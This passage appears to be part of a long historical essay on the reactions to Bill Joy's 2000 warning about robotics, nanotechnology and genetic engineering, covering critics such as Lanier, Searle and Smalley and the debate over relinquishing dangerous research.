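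Witnesses remembered the mood differently. Linksvayer found it not contentious at all, whereas Jones thought the audience was hostile to Joy. Davis thought that people forgot Joy's gloomy message as soon as he finished, in favour of happier stories about technology, and that Joy then sulked. But after the formal programme, a crowd surrounded Joy in the hallway for most of an hour. All three witnesses wrote to the Extropians' list and may have projected some of their own impatience onto the room. Even so, Jones wrote that Joy had "some strong arguments" about future technology that people needed to address.

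### Hofstadter before and after ChatGPT

According to the Ceptual Institute's report, Hofstadter told its author after the symposium that he had heard nothing new that pointed towards his theory, but that he was still hopeful.

Hofstadter had his own reasons to take the forecasters seriously. In his introduction he mentioned David Cope, whose computer program composed music good enough to pass with listeners as the work of human composers. Composing well had seemed to require human experience, which the program lacked. Hofstadter was still occupied with the subject in 2005, when his essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity" appeared in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a volume that also has a chapter by Koza and one about Holland. The essay's title combines the forecasters' main argument with Holland's field and the symposium's question.

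Three years later Hofstadter told an interviewer that he would not want to live in a world with artificial intelligence, which would be "too alien" for him. He preferred a world where computers were still "very very stupid". If Kurzweil's ideas came true, he said, it "certainly would spell the end of human life". These quotations come from Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*. Like Joy, and unlike Moravec, he regarded a world of superior machines as a loss.

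In 2023 Hofstadter changed his mind about how near that world was. He said on a podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that humans were "soon going to be eclipsed" by something as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches. That July he told the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks that ChatGPT was making leaps he had never imagined possible, and that he felt jittery almost every moment of every day.

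Hofstadter had long held that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy, and he now saw programs doing this. He also believed that consciousness comes in degrees and accompanies thinking, so he was willing to grant them some. He based his 2023 judgement on watching what the programs could do, not on a measurement or a new theory, and other people who used the same programs still saw only inanimate tools. But he had no commercial interest in the technology and had hoped for the opposite result. He already feared in 2008 what such machines would mean for people, but he believed they were still far away until ChatGPT changed his mind.

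## Why did some critics reject the forecasts behind the warning?

At Stanford, Holland and Koza doubted the forecasters' dates, but other critics went further. Joy's fear of robots and grey goo depended on the forecasts of Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler, so refuting those forecasts would answer both his alarm and the forecasters' hopes. Several critics tried, each attacking a different part of the forecasts.

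### The nuclear-powered home

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (13 April 2000), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid argued that Joy had left society out of his account. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and director of its research centre in Palo Alto, where both men had worked with Drexler and Merkle. Duguid was a social researcher at Berkeley.

Some critics compared Joy's vision with a prediction from the 1950s. Industrial nuclear plants were barely past the planning stage when futurists predicted that every house would have a small one. The argument seemed inescapable, since innovation would make reactors smaller and cheaper until factories could mass-produce them. Enthusiasts predicted the end of power monopolies and the death of the city, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Both groups overlooked the environmental movement, antinuclear protests, government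 regulators, treaties, and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which together slowed nuclear development "to a crawl".

Brown and Duguid thought the same thing was already happening to genetic engineering. A year earlier it had looked unstoppable. Since then, the agricultural company Cargill had faced protests in poor countries against its patents, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and consumers were boycotting genetically modified foods.

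They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that futurists treated every step after the first as trivial. Joy had reasoned from genetic engineering to a White Plague, from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from a self-copying peptide to a robot species. Each of these is an enormous step, and people would have many chances to regulate or divert the work along the way. Other predictions of the time had failed because they followed a single trend. Forecasters had expected cheap communication to make distance irrelevant, yet the people who built the technology kept crowding into Silicon Valley.

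The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. A household reactor would have needed heavy shielding, expert maintenance and a place to store its waste, so it might well have failed even without protests. Protests and treaties slowed nuclear power, but several governments still built nuclear weapons.

Joy's essay already contained the best reply to Brown and Duguid's argument: the technologies he feared would not need the large plants and rare materials that make nuclear work easy to regulate. A boycott works against Monsanto because it has customers, but would not have stopped the vengeful biologist in Herbert's novel. Their argument works much better against Moravec's robots, because large companies would build them, and governments can tax and regulate companies.

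Brown and Duguid also objected that robots could not learn in any significant way. They wrote that computer science was still about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense, language and social skills of a five-year-old. This was a fair description of the robots of 2000, but they gave no reason why robots would remain unable to learn, and programs like the one that unsettled Hofstadter have since made the point about language out of date.

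The reply ends by comparing Joy with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would starve, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid believed that such warnings help prevent what they predict, because people act on them. Their account of the history is doubtful, since they name nothing that anyone did because of Malthus. But if they were right about warnings, Joy was useful even where his forecast was wrong. They thanked him for his warning but complained that he had "thought little about how to respond".

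### Software that gets slower

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, accepted that computers might be a million times faster in 30 years but denied that this would make them intelligent. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers hold that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and that people are nothing more than such patterns. The most dramatic of these beliefs is that computers will take control of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. The essay appeared on the website Edge in the autumn of 2000, and *Wired* published it that December with the subtitle "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines" (quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism*, 2008).

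Lanier's main technical argument is about software, and he wanted readers to judge it separately from his philosophy. He noticed a kind of reverse Moore's law, in which programs get slower and more bloated as processors get faster. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index all his files. His new laptop was far faster, but indexing had to run overnight.

He gave several reasons for this:

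- The work often grows faster than the data. If a program has to compare every file with every other, for example, ten times as many files require about 100 times as many comparisons. A computer ten times as fast then takes ten times as long.
- Parts of a computer improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them, which created a bottleneck.
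- Software is brittle, or as he put it, "breaks before it bends". Large programs also contain a lot of old code, and pieces that different people wrote for different purposes clash in ways that are hard to find.
- Programmers are in a hurry, partly because faster chips create demand for new versions, so they leave problems for whoever works on the program next.

Some of Lanier's colleagues imagined that software might improve itself, with a neural network growing large enough to rewrite its own operating system. He answered that in every known case, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a drug, but they would need far longer to evolve into owls. He had taken part in research on evolving programs, and more than a decade of such work worldwide had produced nothing that made software in general better.

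Human learning does not fit this rule well. Our ideas have changed enormously over thousands of years, even though our brains have hardly changed. Lanier's evidence also comes mostly from programs that people write line by line, whereas Kurzweil hoped to copy the brain or train neural networks. Lanier admitted that speech recognition had improved, and speech recognition software learns much of its skill from recordings. His argument does show that faster chips are not enough. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun the problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", but he did not rule out such achievements.

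Edge published responses to Lanier's essay from 13 people, including Freeman Dyson, Kevin Kelly and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had criticised by name. Kurzweil also replied, in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge. He agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important, and he took Lanier's enthusiasm for computers to be the missing half of the manifesto. He added that it was not always clear whether Joy had another half. Some transhumanists also conceded part of Lanier's case. Anders Sandberg told the Extropians' mailing list that the essay had not impressed him much overall, but that the subject attracted a lot of badly thought-out "fluff", some of it his own.

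Lanier and Joy had both spent their careers working with unreliable programs. Joy expected safeguards to fail because people write bad software, while Lanier expected the dangerous machines to fail for the same reason. Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity just as the robots were about to consume it. Both could be partly right, because a program can work well enough to do harm and still be too unreliable to control. Lanier's argument is therefore reassuring only if software is so bad that the machines never become capable of harm.

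He extended the argument to engineered diseases. He wrote that a lone madman could design a plague only with cheap, powerful software to guide the work, and that software for this purpose would remain poor. But someone could make a dangerous germ without designing a new one, by copying or slightly altering one that already works.

Lanier's own fear was inequality. He thought bad software would keep life extension so expensive that only the richest people could afford it, and that by the middle of the century they might hardly belong to the same species as everyone else.

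### Searle's room and Kasparov's opponent

Searle, the philosopher who had argued with Kurzweil in the hotel bar, reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for the *New York Review of Books* on 8 April 1999, a year before Joy's essay. According to The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, he found "a series of conceptual confusions" in the book. The same article cites a review in *Science* by Diane Proudfoot, who thought Kurzweil's mistakes in history and philosophy left little reason to trust his predictions.

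Searle relied on his Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together replies. The replies are so good that people outside believe he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, and Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. He argued that Kasparov was consciously looking at the board and thinking about his next move, while the computer that beat him at chess only manipulated symbols, which had only the meaning people had given them.

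Kurzweil replied, in extracts that Amara Angelica posted on the Extropians' list in July 2001, that the argument would also show that the human brain has no understanding. He reasoned that a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese any more than the man in the room does, yet a brain full of neurons can. Searle answered objections of this kind by saying that a brain produces consciousness through its biology, and that a program can imitate this process without reproducing it. Neither side had an experiment that could settle the dispute, which Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, saw as reflecting a gulf between the intuitions of traditional philosophers and the new sciences of mind.

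Joy's warning doesn't depend on whether Searle was right about machine consciousness. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, Searle assumed that the machine gave perfect replies and had all the abilities it appeared to have, and he denied only that it had a mind. A machine without a mind could still beat Kasparov at chess, and Moravec's robot companies could still price people out of existence. To reassure Joy, Searle would have had to show that some abilities require consciousness, but he assumed the opposite.

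Searle's argument does much more damage to the hopes of Kurzweil and Moravec. If he was right, people who moved their minds into computers would die and leave behind a convincing imitation. Moravec's "mind children" would inherit the world without experiencing any of it. That would make Joy's forecast considerably worse, because even someone who would gladly give way to superior minds would have no reason to give way to mindless machines.

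### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Brown and Duguid believed the simulations by Drexler and Merkle had shown that nanomachines were possible in theory. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, disagreed. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, and he strongly supported other kinds of nanotechnology. He set out his objections to assemblers in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American.

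He began by supposing that an assembler could place up to a billion atoms a second. At that rate, one assembler would need about 19 million years to place the roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms in 12 grams of carbon. A trillion assemblers could do it in ten minutes, and one assembler that copied itself could become a trillion after 40 doublings. This is why self-replication was so important to Drexler's early vision, and an argument against self-copying assemblers would rule out both the promised abundance and the grey goo.

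Smalley argued that when an assembler adds an atom, it must also control all the atoms nearby, because chemical bonds depend on their exact positions. He had earlier put their number at 10 to 20, each free to move in three directions, which makes up to 60 movements to control at once. If every atom needs its own manipulator, the manipulators are too big to fit into the available space, which is about a nanometre wide, because they are made of atoms themselves. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom will often stick to the manipulator that carries it and not come off in the right place.

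Drexler answered in an open letter. It began the exchange in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules so that they underwent ordinary chemical reactions. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build complicated molecules without holding each atom.

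Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but pointed out that the ones we know work in water. A machine that depended on them could make the materials of living things but not steel, copper or silicon crystals. If Drexler wanted to do similar chemistry without water, he would have to explain how, because chemists had not managed it in centuries.

Drexler then described a factory instead of a swarm of robots. Tiny conveyors would carry molecules to machines that press them together in a chosen position. Keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions, and bonds within each molecule would hold its atoms together without help. He claimed that, with well-chosen molecules, a device could perform millions of reactions a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but seldom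 the desired one. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. In his view, the list of reactions that would work reliably was bound to be "very, very short".

Drexler and Smalley really disagreed about how long that list was, and neither could say. Drexler had no working machine to back up his calculations, and Smalley couldn't prove that his pessimism was right, though he had good reasons for it. The Foresight Institute later claimed that Smalley had conceded the central scientific issue. This is too generous to Drexler, since Smalley had accepted only that enzyme-like tools could work, and he still thought they would need a liquid. The New Atlantis wrote that the two seemed to be talking past each other.

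Smalley's argument is strong against a universal machine that can build almost anything, which is how Drexler originally pictured the assembler. It is a much weaker reason not to worry about self-replication, because living cells replicate in water all the time. Smalley acknowledged that a water-based nanobot was conceivable, though he expected it to have many weaknesses. His chemical objections do not apply to an engineered plague.

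### Was Smalley answering Joy?

Smalley's objections predated Joy's essay. He had explained both finger problems, and made the comparison with love, in an interview in November 1997, after giving the keynote speech at a Foresight conference. Pescovitz included the interview in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, published in the *Los Angeles Times*. When Hal Finney posted excerpts from the 2001 article on the Extropians' list, he remarked that it had little new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms. Chemical doubts about Drexler were older still. Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) had opened a published debate with Drexler under the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen".

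Richard Smalley's conclusion became much harsher after Joy's essay. In 1997 he thought that an assembler might work if it had a catalyst or enzyme at the end of its finger, and he spoke affectionately of the conference's enthusiasts. In August 2000 he said on the radio that worrying about runaway replicators was "a silly concern" at the moment, and that people would have time to deal with dangers as they arose, according to Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley comments on runaway replicators*. In a contribution to a government report, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he called self-copying nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" and urged the United States not to let fear of them stop its new research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

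Joy had done a lot to spread those fears, and Baum named Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* as two notable examples of how they had reached the public. So Joy probably helped to provoke the campaign, though Smalley blamed Drexler and doesn't mention Joy in the reprinted passage or the letters of 2003. At the end of the exchange, Smalley described reading 30 school essays on nanotechnology, nearly half of which treated self-copying nanobots as possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. His concern for the children explains why he cared so much about the question, but it has no bearing on whether the machines could work.

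### One camp in two moods

Most of these critics thought Joy's agreement with the forecasters mattered more than his differences with them. Brown and Duguid counted him among the "digerati", the digital elite, and compared the two sides to the optimists and pessimists of the nuclear age, though they preferred his alarm to his colleagues' complacency. Lanier wrote that a thoughtful person might respond to Moore's law with awe or terror, and that Joy "accepts the pronouncements" of Kurzweil and others. Smalley described nanobots as "both enabling fantasy and dark nightmare". An article on Edge similarly compared Joy with Robert Freitas, the analyst of grey goo. Both were convinced that nanotechnology, which hardly existed yet, would dominate the next industrial revolution, "Joy with grave concern and Freitas full of hope". Searle is an exception because he reviewed Kurzweil's book before Joy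 had published anything on the subject.

The critics were right to group Joy with the forecasters on robots and assemblers, because he had accepted their claims about both on trust. They were less fair to the rest of his case. His fear of engineered disease did not depend on Kurzweil's forecasts, and his distrust of software was close to Lanier's.

Lanier's account also bears on where the fear of advanced AI came from. He doesn't mention the Extropians. He found the believers in elite technical universities and the businesses of the internet boom, and traced their most basic belief to Wiener, Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. As far as he could tell, a large number of his friends and colleagues expected some version of the upheaval. If he was right, an engineer like Joy could have heard the forecast almost anywhere in his profession. But Lanier was describing people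 he knew, and he didn't count them. He also wrote that a stream of books over the previous 20 years had spread these beliefs, with Kurzweil's among the latest, so his colleagues may have reached the forecast on their own or taken it from the same authors Joy read.

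## Could dangerous research be given up, as Joy proposed?

Joy proposed relinquishment as a response to the dangers, although Brown and Duguid complained that he had hardly thought about how to respond. Kurzweil, Merkle and Max More objected to the proposal, but they all expected the kinds of machines Joy feared. They couldn't dismiss his warning as fantasy, so they had to explain what was wrong with his remedy.

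### What Joy asked for

In October 1999 Joy asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences only for a discussion about what people want to become. Six months later, in Wired (2000), he called relinquishment the "only realistic alternative", which meant limiting both dangerous technologies and "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Limiting knowledge goes much further than limiting technology. Joy thought it necessary because he feared knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Anyone who has an idea can copy it, so research would have to stop before the discovery is made. Joy acknowledged that his society had long valued open access to information, but he argued for reconsidering even this value if it put everyone in danger of extinction.

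Joy never listed the research he wanted to ban, so a geneticist could not have worked out from his essay which experiments to cancel. He wrote about "certain GNR technologies" and about telling forbidden work from legitimate work, so he apparently expected some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to continue.

Joy admitted that enforcement would be difficult. He wrote that in 1945 people could separate the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology reasonably well and could easily measure radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics have no such dividing line, and companies do most of the work. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, in computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal their secrets to inspectors, so he suggested new forms of protection for intellectual property. The Register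 (2000) found the inspections impractical but the suggestion about intellectual property interesting.

Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice, because inspectors can see a laboratory's equipment but colleagues often know what its owners intend to do with it. He was answering a call by Hans Bethe, a senior physicist from the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy repeated the proposal at a conference in Camden, Maine. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, a London group had already written such an oath.

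A code like this could work in a company or a government laboratory, where many people know about a project. But it would not stop the vengeful biologist in Herbert's novel, who has no colleagues to report him.

### Nixon's decision and the Soviet laboratories

Joy's main evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology is the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Freeman Dyson, the physicist whom Joy had quoted on Hiroshima, gave a fuller account of it in The New York Review of Books in February 2003. The biologist Matthew Meselson was a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson convinced Kissinger, and Kissinger convinced Nixon, that the weapons were more dangerous to the United States than to any enemy, because the country would hardly ever want to use them and terrorists might get hold of them. In 1969 Nixon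 announced that the United States was ending the programme and destroying its stockpile. Britain soon followed, and in 1972 both countries and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons permanently.

The Soviet Union then broke the convention on a large scale, developing and stockpiling new weapons until the country collapsed in 1991. Joy calls the American decision a "shining example of relinquishment" and doesn't mention the Soviet programme alongside it.

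The Soviet violation shows that signing a treaty is little evidence that a country will comply, but it doesn't make Nixon's decision a mistake. Meselson's argument didn't depend on Soviet honesty. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and would have gained little by matching the Soviet biological weapons. A country can safely give up a weapon on its own if the weapon would be of little use to it even when a rival has one. That condition seems much less likely to hold for assemblers or intelligent machines, which Joy expected to be enormously profitable.

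The convention also banned weapons but not knowledge, and biologists went on studying dangerous germs to treat and prevent disease. The precedent therefore supports Joy's call to stop developing certain technologies much better than his call to limit what people learn.

The Biological Weapons Convention gives the least support to Joy's plan for inspections, because it had no inspection system. Diplomats were still negotiating one when Joy wrote. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because inspections might expose companies' secrets, a difficulty Joy had foreseen. The Soviet weapons programme partly supports his faith in insiders to reveal violations. Western governments learned its real scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989, but by then thousands of scientists had kept the secret for more than 15 years.

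Dyson accepted that nobody could verify the convention and that secret stockpiles might still exist in Russia and elsewhere. He thought the world was far better off with it anyway, because without it no country would have legal grounds to complain about another's weapons. This is a good defence of an imperfect treaty, but Joy wanted protection against extinction, and a treaty that only reduces the number of programmes may not provide that.

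Joy also described a failed attempt. After World War II, Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that nations hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The plan that grew out of it went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb three years later. Nuclear weapons were far more useful to governments than biological weapons, which probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

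### How much to give up

Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to halting a whole field, such as nanotechnology, for three reasons.

The first objection was that there was no single project to cancel. Nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, and many separate projects were contributing to it. The second was that giving up the research would do harm. Abandoning biotechnology would mean telling millions of cancer patients that nobody would develop the treatments they were waiting for, and a country that gave up such technologies would be committing "economic suicide". The third was that a ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

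Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular dangerous designs rather than imposing a broad ban. His main example was a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. He also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he conceded would conflict with privacy.

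Kurzweil's third reason also counts against his own proposal, since a terrorist would ignore a narrow ban as readily as a broad one. But few people would have a reason to break the narrow ban. Banning nanotechnology would take away medicines, materials and profits that millions of people want, while almost nothing would be lost by banning only machines that replicate in the wild. The authorities could then concentrate on the few people who still wanted to build them.

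Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's argument that nobody can discard the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. He agreed that the two are entangled, but disagreed with Kaczynski about the balance of good and harm. Fine-grained relinquishment, however, works only if people can separate some bad parts from the good. Kurzweil's example suggests that they can in nanotechnology. It is harder in biology, because the knowledge that helps a researcher make a vaccine may also help someone make a germ more dangerous.

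Kurzweil took some comfort from the record of computer viruses. They copy themselves and many people write them, yet he estimated that their harm is less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything that could kill. But a network can recover from a bad virus, and its defenders learn from each attack. The average harm from thousands of small attacks is little help in predicting the worst one, and Joy was worried about a first attack that would leave no survivors to learn from it.

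Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their public debate suggests. Kurzweil opposed relinquishing "broad areas" of technology, whereas Joy had written of "certain" technologies without naming them. By Kurzweil's account, both agreed that technology should progress, and they differed over how narrowly to define what should be given up.

### Machines that wait for instructions

Merkle argued that relinquishment would keep people ignorant of the dangers they might have to face, leave the technology to bad actors and forfeit its benefits. He intended his broadcast architecture to make nanomachines safe enough that nobody would have to give them up.

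Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that living things carry a complete set of plans for themselves, as did von Neumann's imagined self-copying machines and Drexler's original assembler. A self-copying machine doesn't logically need to carry its own plans, as a NASA study observed in 1980. In the broadcast architecture, the plans stay in a central computer, which sends instructions one at a time for the machines to carry out. A machine that escapes no longer gets instructions, so it can't copy itself.

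Drexler's artificial "vitamin" applies the same principle to materials. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the two designs "eliminate almost any possibility" of copying outside a very controlled setting. To copy itself, an escaped machine would have to find both the plans and the material it lacks.

These designs would protect well against the laboratory accident Joy described, but much less well against sabotage. Someone who broke into the central computer, or imitated its signals, could send harmful instructions to every machine within range. Someone who wanted a weapon could also build machines that carry their own plans. The designs don't help with engineered germs either. Kurzweil acknowledged that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology as it exists, because a cell contains its own plans.

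How much people would lose by giving up self-copying machines depends on whether manufacturers need them. Merkle and Freitas, in *Self-Replicating Systems in Nanotechnology*, call them an obvious and very effective way to reduce costs. In the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, Drexler, who had come to prefer factories of tiny tools, calls self-copying machines needlessly inefficient and complicated. Kurzweil (2006) was less reassured because he thought the factories would still have self-replication hidden within them. But a factory on a bench can't spread like pollen, so if Drexler was right about the costs, manufacturers could give up free-living replicators and lose very little.

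### The cost of waiting

Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, replied to Joy in May 2000. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), he argues that relinquishment can't work and would be wrong even if it could.

More's practical argument is that six billion people will never agree to give up technologies that could cure, enrich or defend them. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although they terrified everyone and were relatively easy to detect. He accepted fine-grained relinquishment for people willing to practise it, but expected less cautious developers to refuse. He concluded that open societies had to develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves, and compared unilateral relinquishment to unilateral disarmament.

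More also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief costs little and might save them from an infinite loss. In Joy's version, the possible loss is the human species. Relinquishment is worth its price if

(reduction in the chance of extinction) × (loss if extinction happens) > (cost of relinquishment).

Max More didn't dispute that the loss would be terrible. He put the chance of a successful global ban at practically zero, and thought a partial ban would increase the risk by disarming responsible people. If he was right, a ban would not reduce the risk and might increase it, so Joy's argument fails however large the loss is. But if a ban reduced the risk even a little, the size of the loss would be a strong reason to adopt it.

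More's moral argument concerns the people who would die of ageing and disease while waiting for cures. He called these daily deaths the "serial extinction of humanity". About six billion people were alive in 2000, and roughly 50 million died each year. By a rough calculation, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million of the living on average, slightly more than a year's deaths. A ban that achieved this would justify delaying a cure for every cause of death by about a year, and a ten-point reduction would justify about 12 years. This calculation leaves out people not yet born, and including them would favour Joy. But More had a point, because a long delay would let many people die even if the ban did little to reduce the risk.

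He also said that relinquishment might not be right even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above mere survival. This is hard to accept even given his values, since extinction would end the search too.

More's answer is least convincing on disease. He dismissed genetic engineering as an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence. But in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, given to Congress, Kurzweil called self-replicating biotechnology the most immediate danger and wanted much more work on antiviral drugs.

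### Dyson and the printers

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, Dyson and Joy debated whether technology was out of control. To make the debate interesting, each took an extreme position. Joy argued for the precautionary principle, which in Dyson's strict version forbids any action that increases the risk of a major disaster, whatever its benefits. Dyson wanted to weigh the risks against the benefits and costs, including any loss of freedom. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real.

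Dyson objected that Joy had ignored what biologists had already done. When they learned to splice genes in the 1970s, they realised that someone might put the gene for a deadly toxin into bacteria that normally live in people. Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a moratorium, and biologists everywhere halted the experiments for ten months. Two international conferences then worked out guidelines that forbade the most dangerous experiments and required stricter containment for riskier ones. According to Dyson, no serious health hazard had arisen from such experiments in 25 years.

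Joy could have cited the biologists who voluntarily stopped a promising line of research before it had hurt anyone, and who gave up the worst part of it for good. But their pause was short, and they had to persuade only their own profession. A similar pause would be much harder to arrange once any college laboratory could make a dangerous germ, as Kurzweil expected.

Dyson's deeper objection was to censorship. In 1644 the poet John Milton had urged the English Parliament to let people print books without a licence and to punish harmful ones afterwards. Dyson thought the argument still worked with the word "experiment" in place of "book". He took the old fear of books seriously, since religious doctrines had helped cause the wars that devastated Germany and England.

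Seventeenth-century Europe survived its wars of religion and could go on arguing about books, but punishing people afterwards is a poor safeguard against a plague that might leave nobody alive to punish or protect. The gene-splicing guidelines that Dyson praised also forbid some experiments in advance, so his disagreement with Joy seems to be mostly about who should forbid them. He trusted scientists to restrain themselves but didn't trust governments to decide what scientists may learn.

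### Research that is easy to hide

In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) applied the case against relinquishment to artificial intelligence. He accepted much of Joy's forecast and relied, as Joy had, on Moravec and Kurzweil. He expected hardware to match the brain between 2025 and 2030.

McGinnis argued that a ban would fail because AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes, and because people can easily hide research on it. Governments would have a strong motive to cheat, since better computing makes for better weapons. The countries that obeyed the ban would fall behind those that didn't, so regulation would empower "the worst nations on earth". Meselson had argued that the United States could give up biological weapons without worrying much about Soviet cheating, but McGinnis thought it couldn't do the same with AI.

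McGinnis wanted the government to fund civilian research into "friendly AI", which wouldn't harm people or limit their freedom through malevolence or stupidity. Such a system might also help prevent less friendly ones. He was confident largely because he thought people feared AI from wrongly imagining that it would share human malice. But Moravec's robots priced people out of existence without any malice. McGinnis's proposal also requires researchers to work out how to build a friendly machine before somebody builds an unfriendly one, and government money makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

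### Joy's later proposals

Joy made his plan more specific in an article for *The Washington Post*, which Dyson quotes in The New York Review of Books. It has five steps:

1. Scientists, technologists and corporate leaders take a vow not to work on weapons of mass destruction.
2. An international body publicly examines the dangers and ethics of new technology.
3. Stricter liability makes companies responsible for the consequences of their work, through insurance.
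4. International control covers knowledge and technologies that have great potential but are too dangerous to sell.
5. People relinquish whatever is so dangerous that it should never be available.

This approach improves on Joy's essay because it reserves complete relinquishment for the worst cases. International control resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Joy already had a model for public discussion in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had debated arms control since 1957, though he thought they had begun about 15 years too late.

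The insurance proposal is the most original. An insurer would estimate the danger of a company's research, and a high premium would make dangerous work unprofitable without a government ban. But Joy had already cited the main difficulty in a note to his essay. David Forrest had argued that no nanotechnology company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so if developers were strictly liable for it, nobody should develop the technology. Insurance can discourage accidents that a company could pay for, but not the catastrophe that worried Joy most.

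Joy and Kurzweil eventually agreed on something to restrict. In October 2005, after the American government had published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, they wrote a joint article in the *New York Times* calling the publication extremely foolish. They wanted international agreements to limit the release of such information and a large programme to develop defences against new viruses. Their proposal came too late for the 1918 genome, which was already on the internet. It was also much narrower than giving up a field of research, because it would limit the spread of only one dangerous piece of knowledge.

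At the 2006 TED conference, Joy talked about technologies that excited him and others that worried him. In *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010) summarized his message as proceeding with caution, because people can't pick the future but can steer it. Danaylov thought Joy had changed from an apparent pessimist into a cautious optimist.

### From guidelines to law

The closest thing to relinquishment in nanotechnology was the Foresight Institute's guideline against machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Drafting began at a workshop in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay, so it can't have been a response to him. The guideline was voluntary, and nobody could yet build the machines it forbade, so researchers could follow it without giving anything up.

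The United States did not slow nanotechnology down. In December 2003, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised billions of dollars for research. The Act also ordered a study of whether responsible development required standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. These subjects closely match those disputed by Joy and his critics, but Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute had raised them too, so one can't tell how much of the list was due to Joy.

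Drexler thought fear had held back one branch of the field. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, he writes that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States, and he blames a public misconception that began with a misreading of his book. If he is right, a country can neglect a line of research for years without a treaty or inspectors. But the taboo affected a distant technology that no company was yet selling, so it doesn't show that a government could stop a profitable one.

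### Mirror bacteria and superintelligence

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the predators that limit natural bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts. Some of the signatories had worked towards creating mirror cells.

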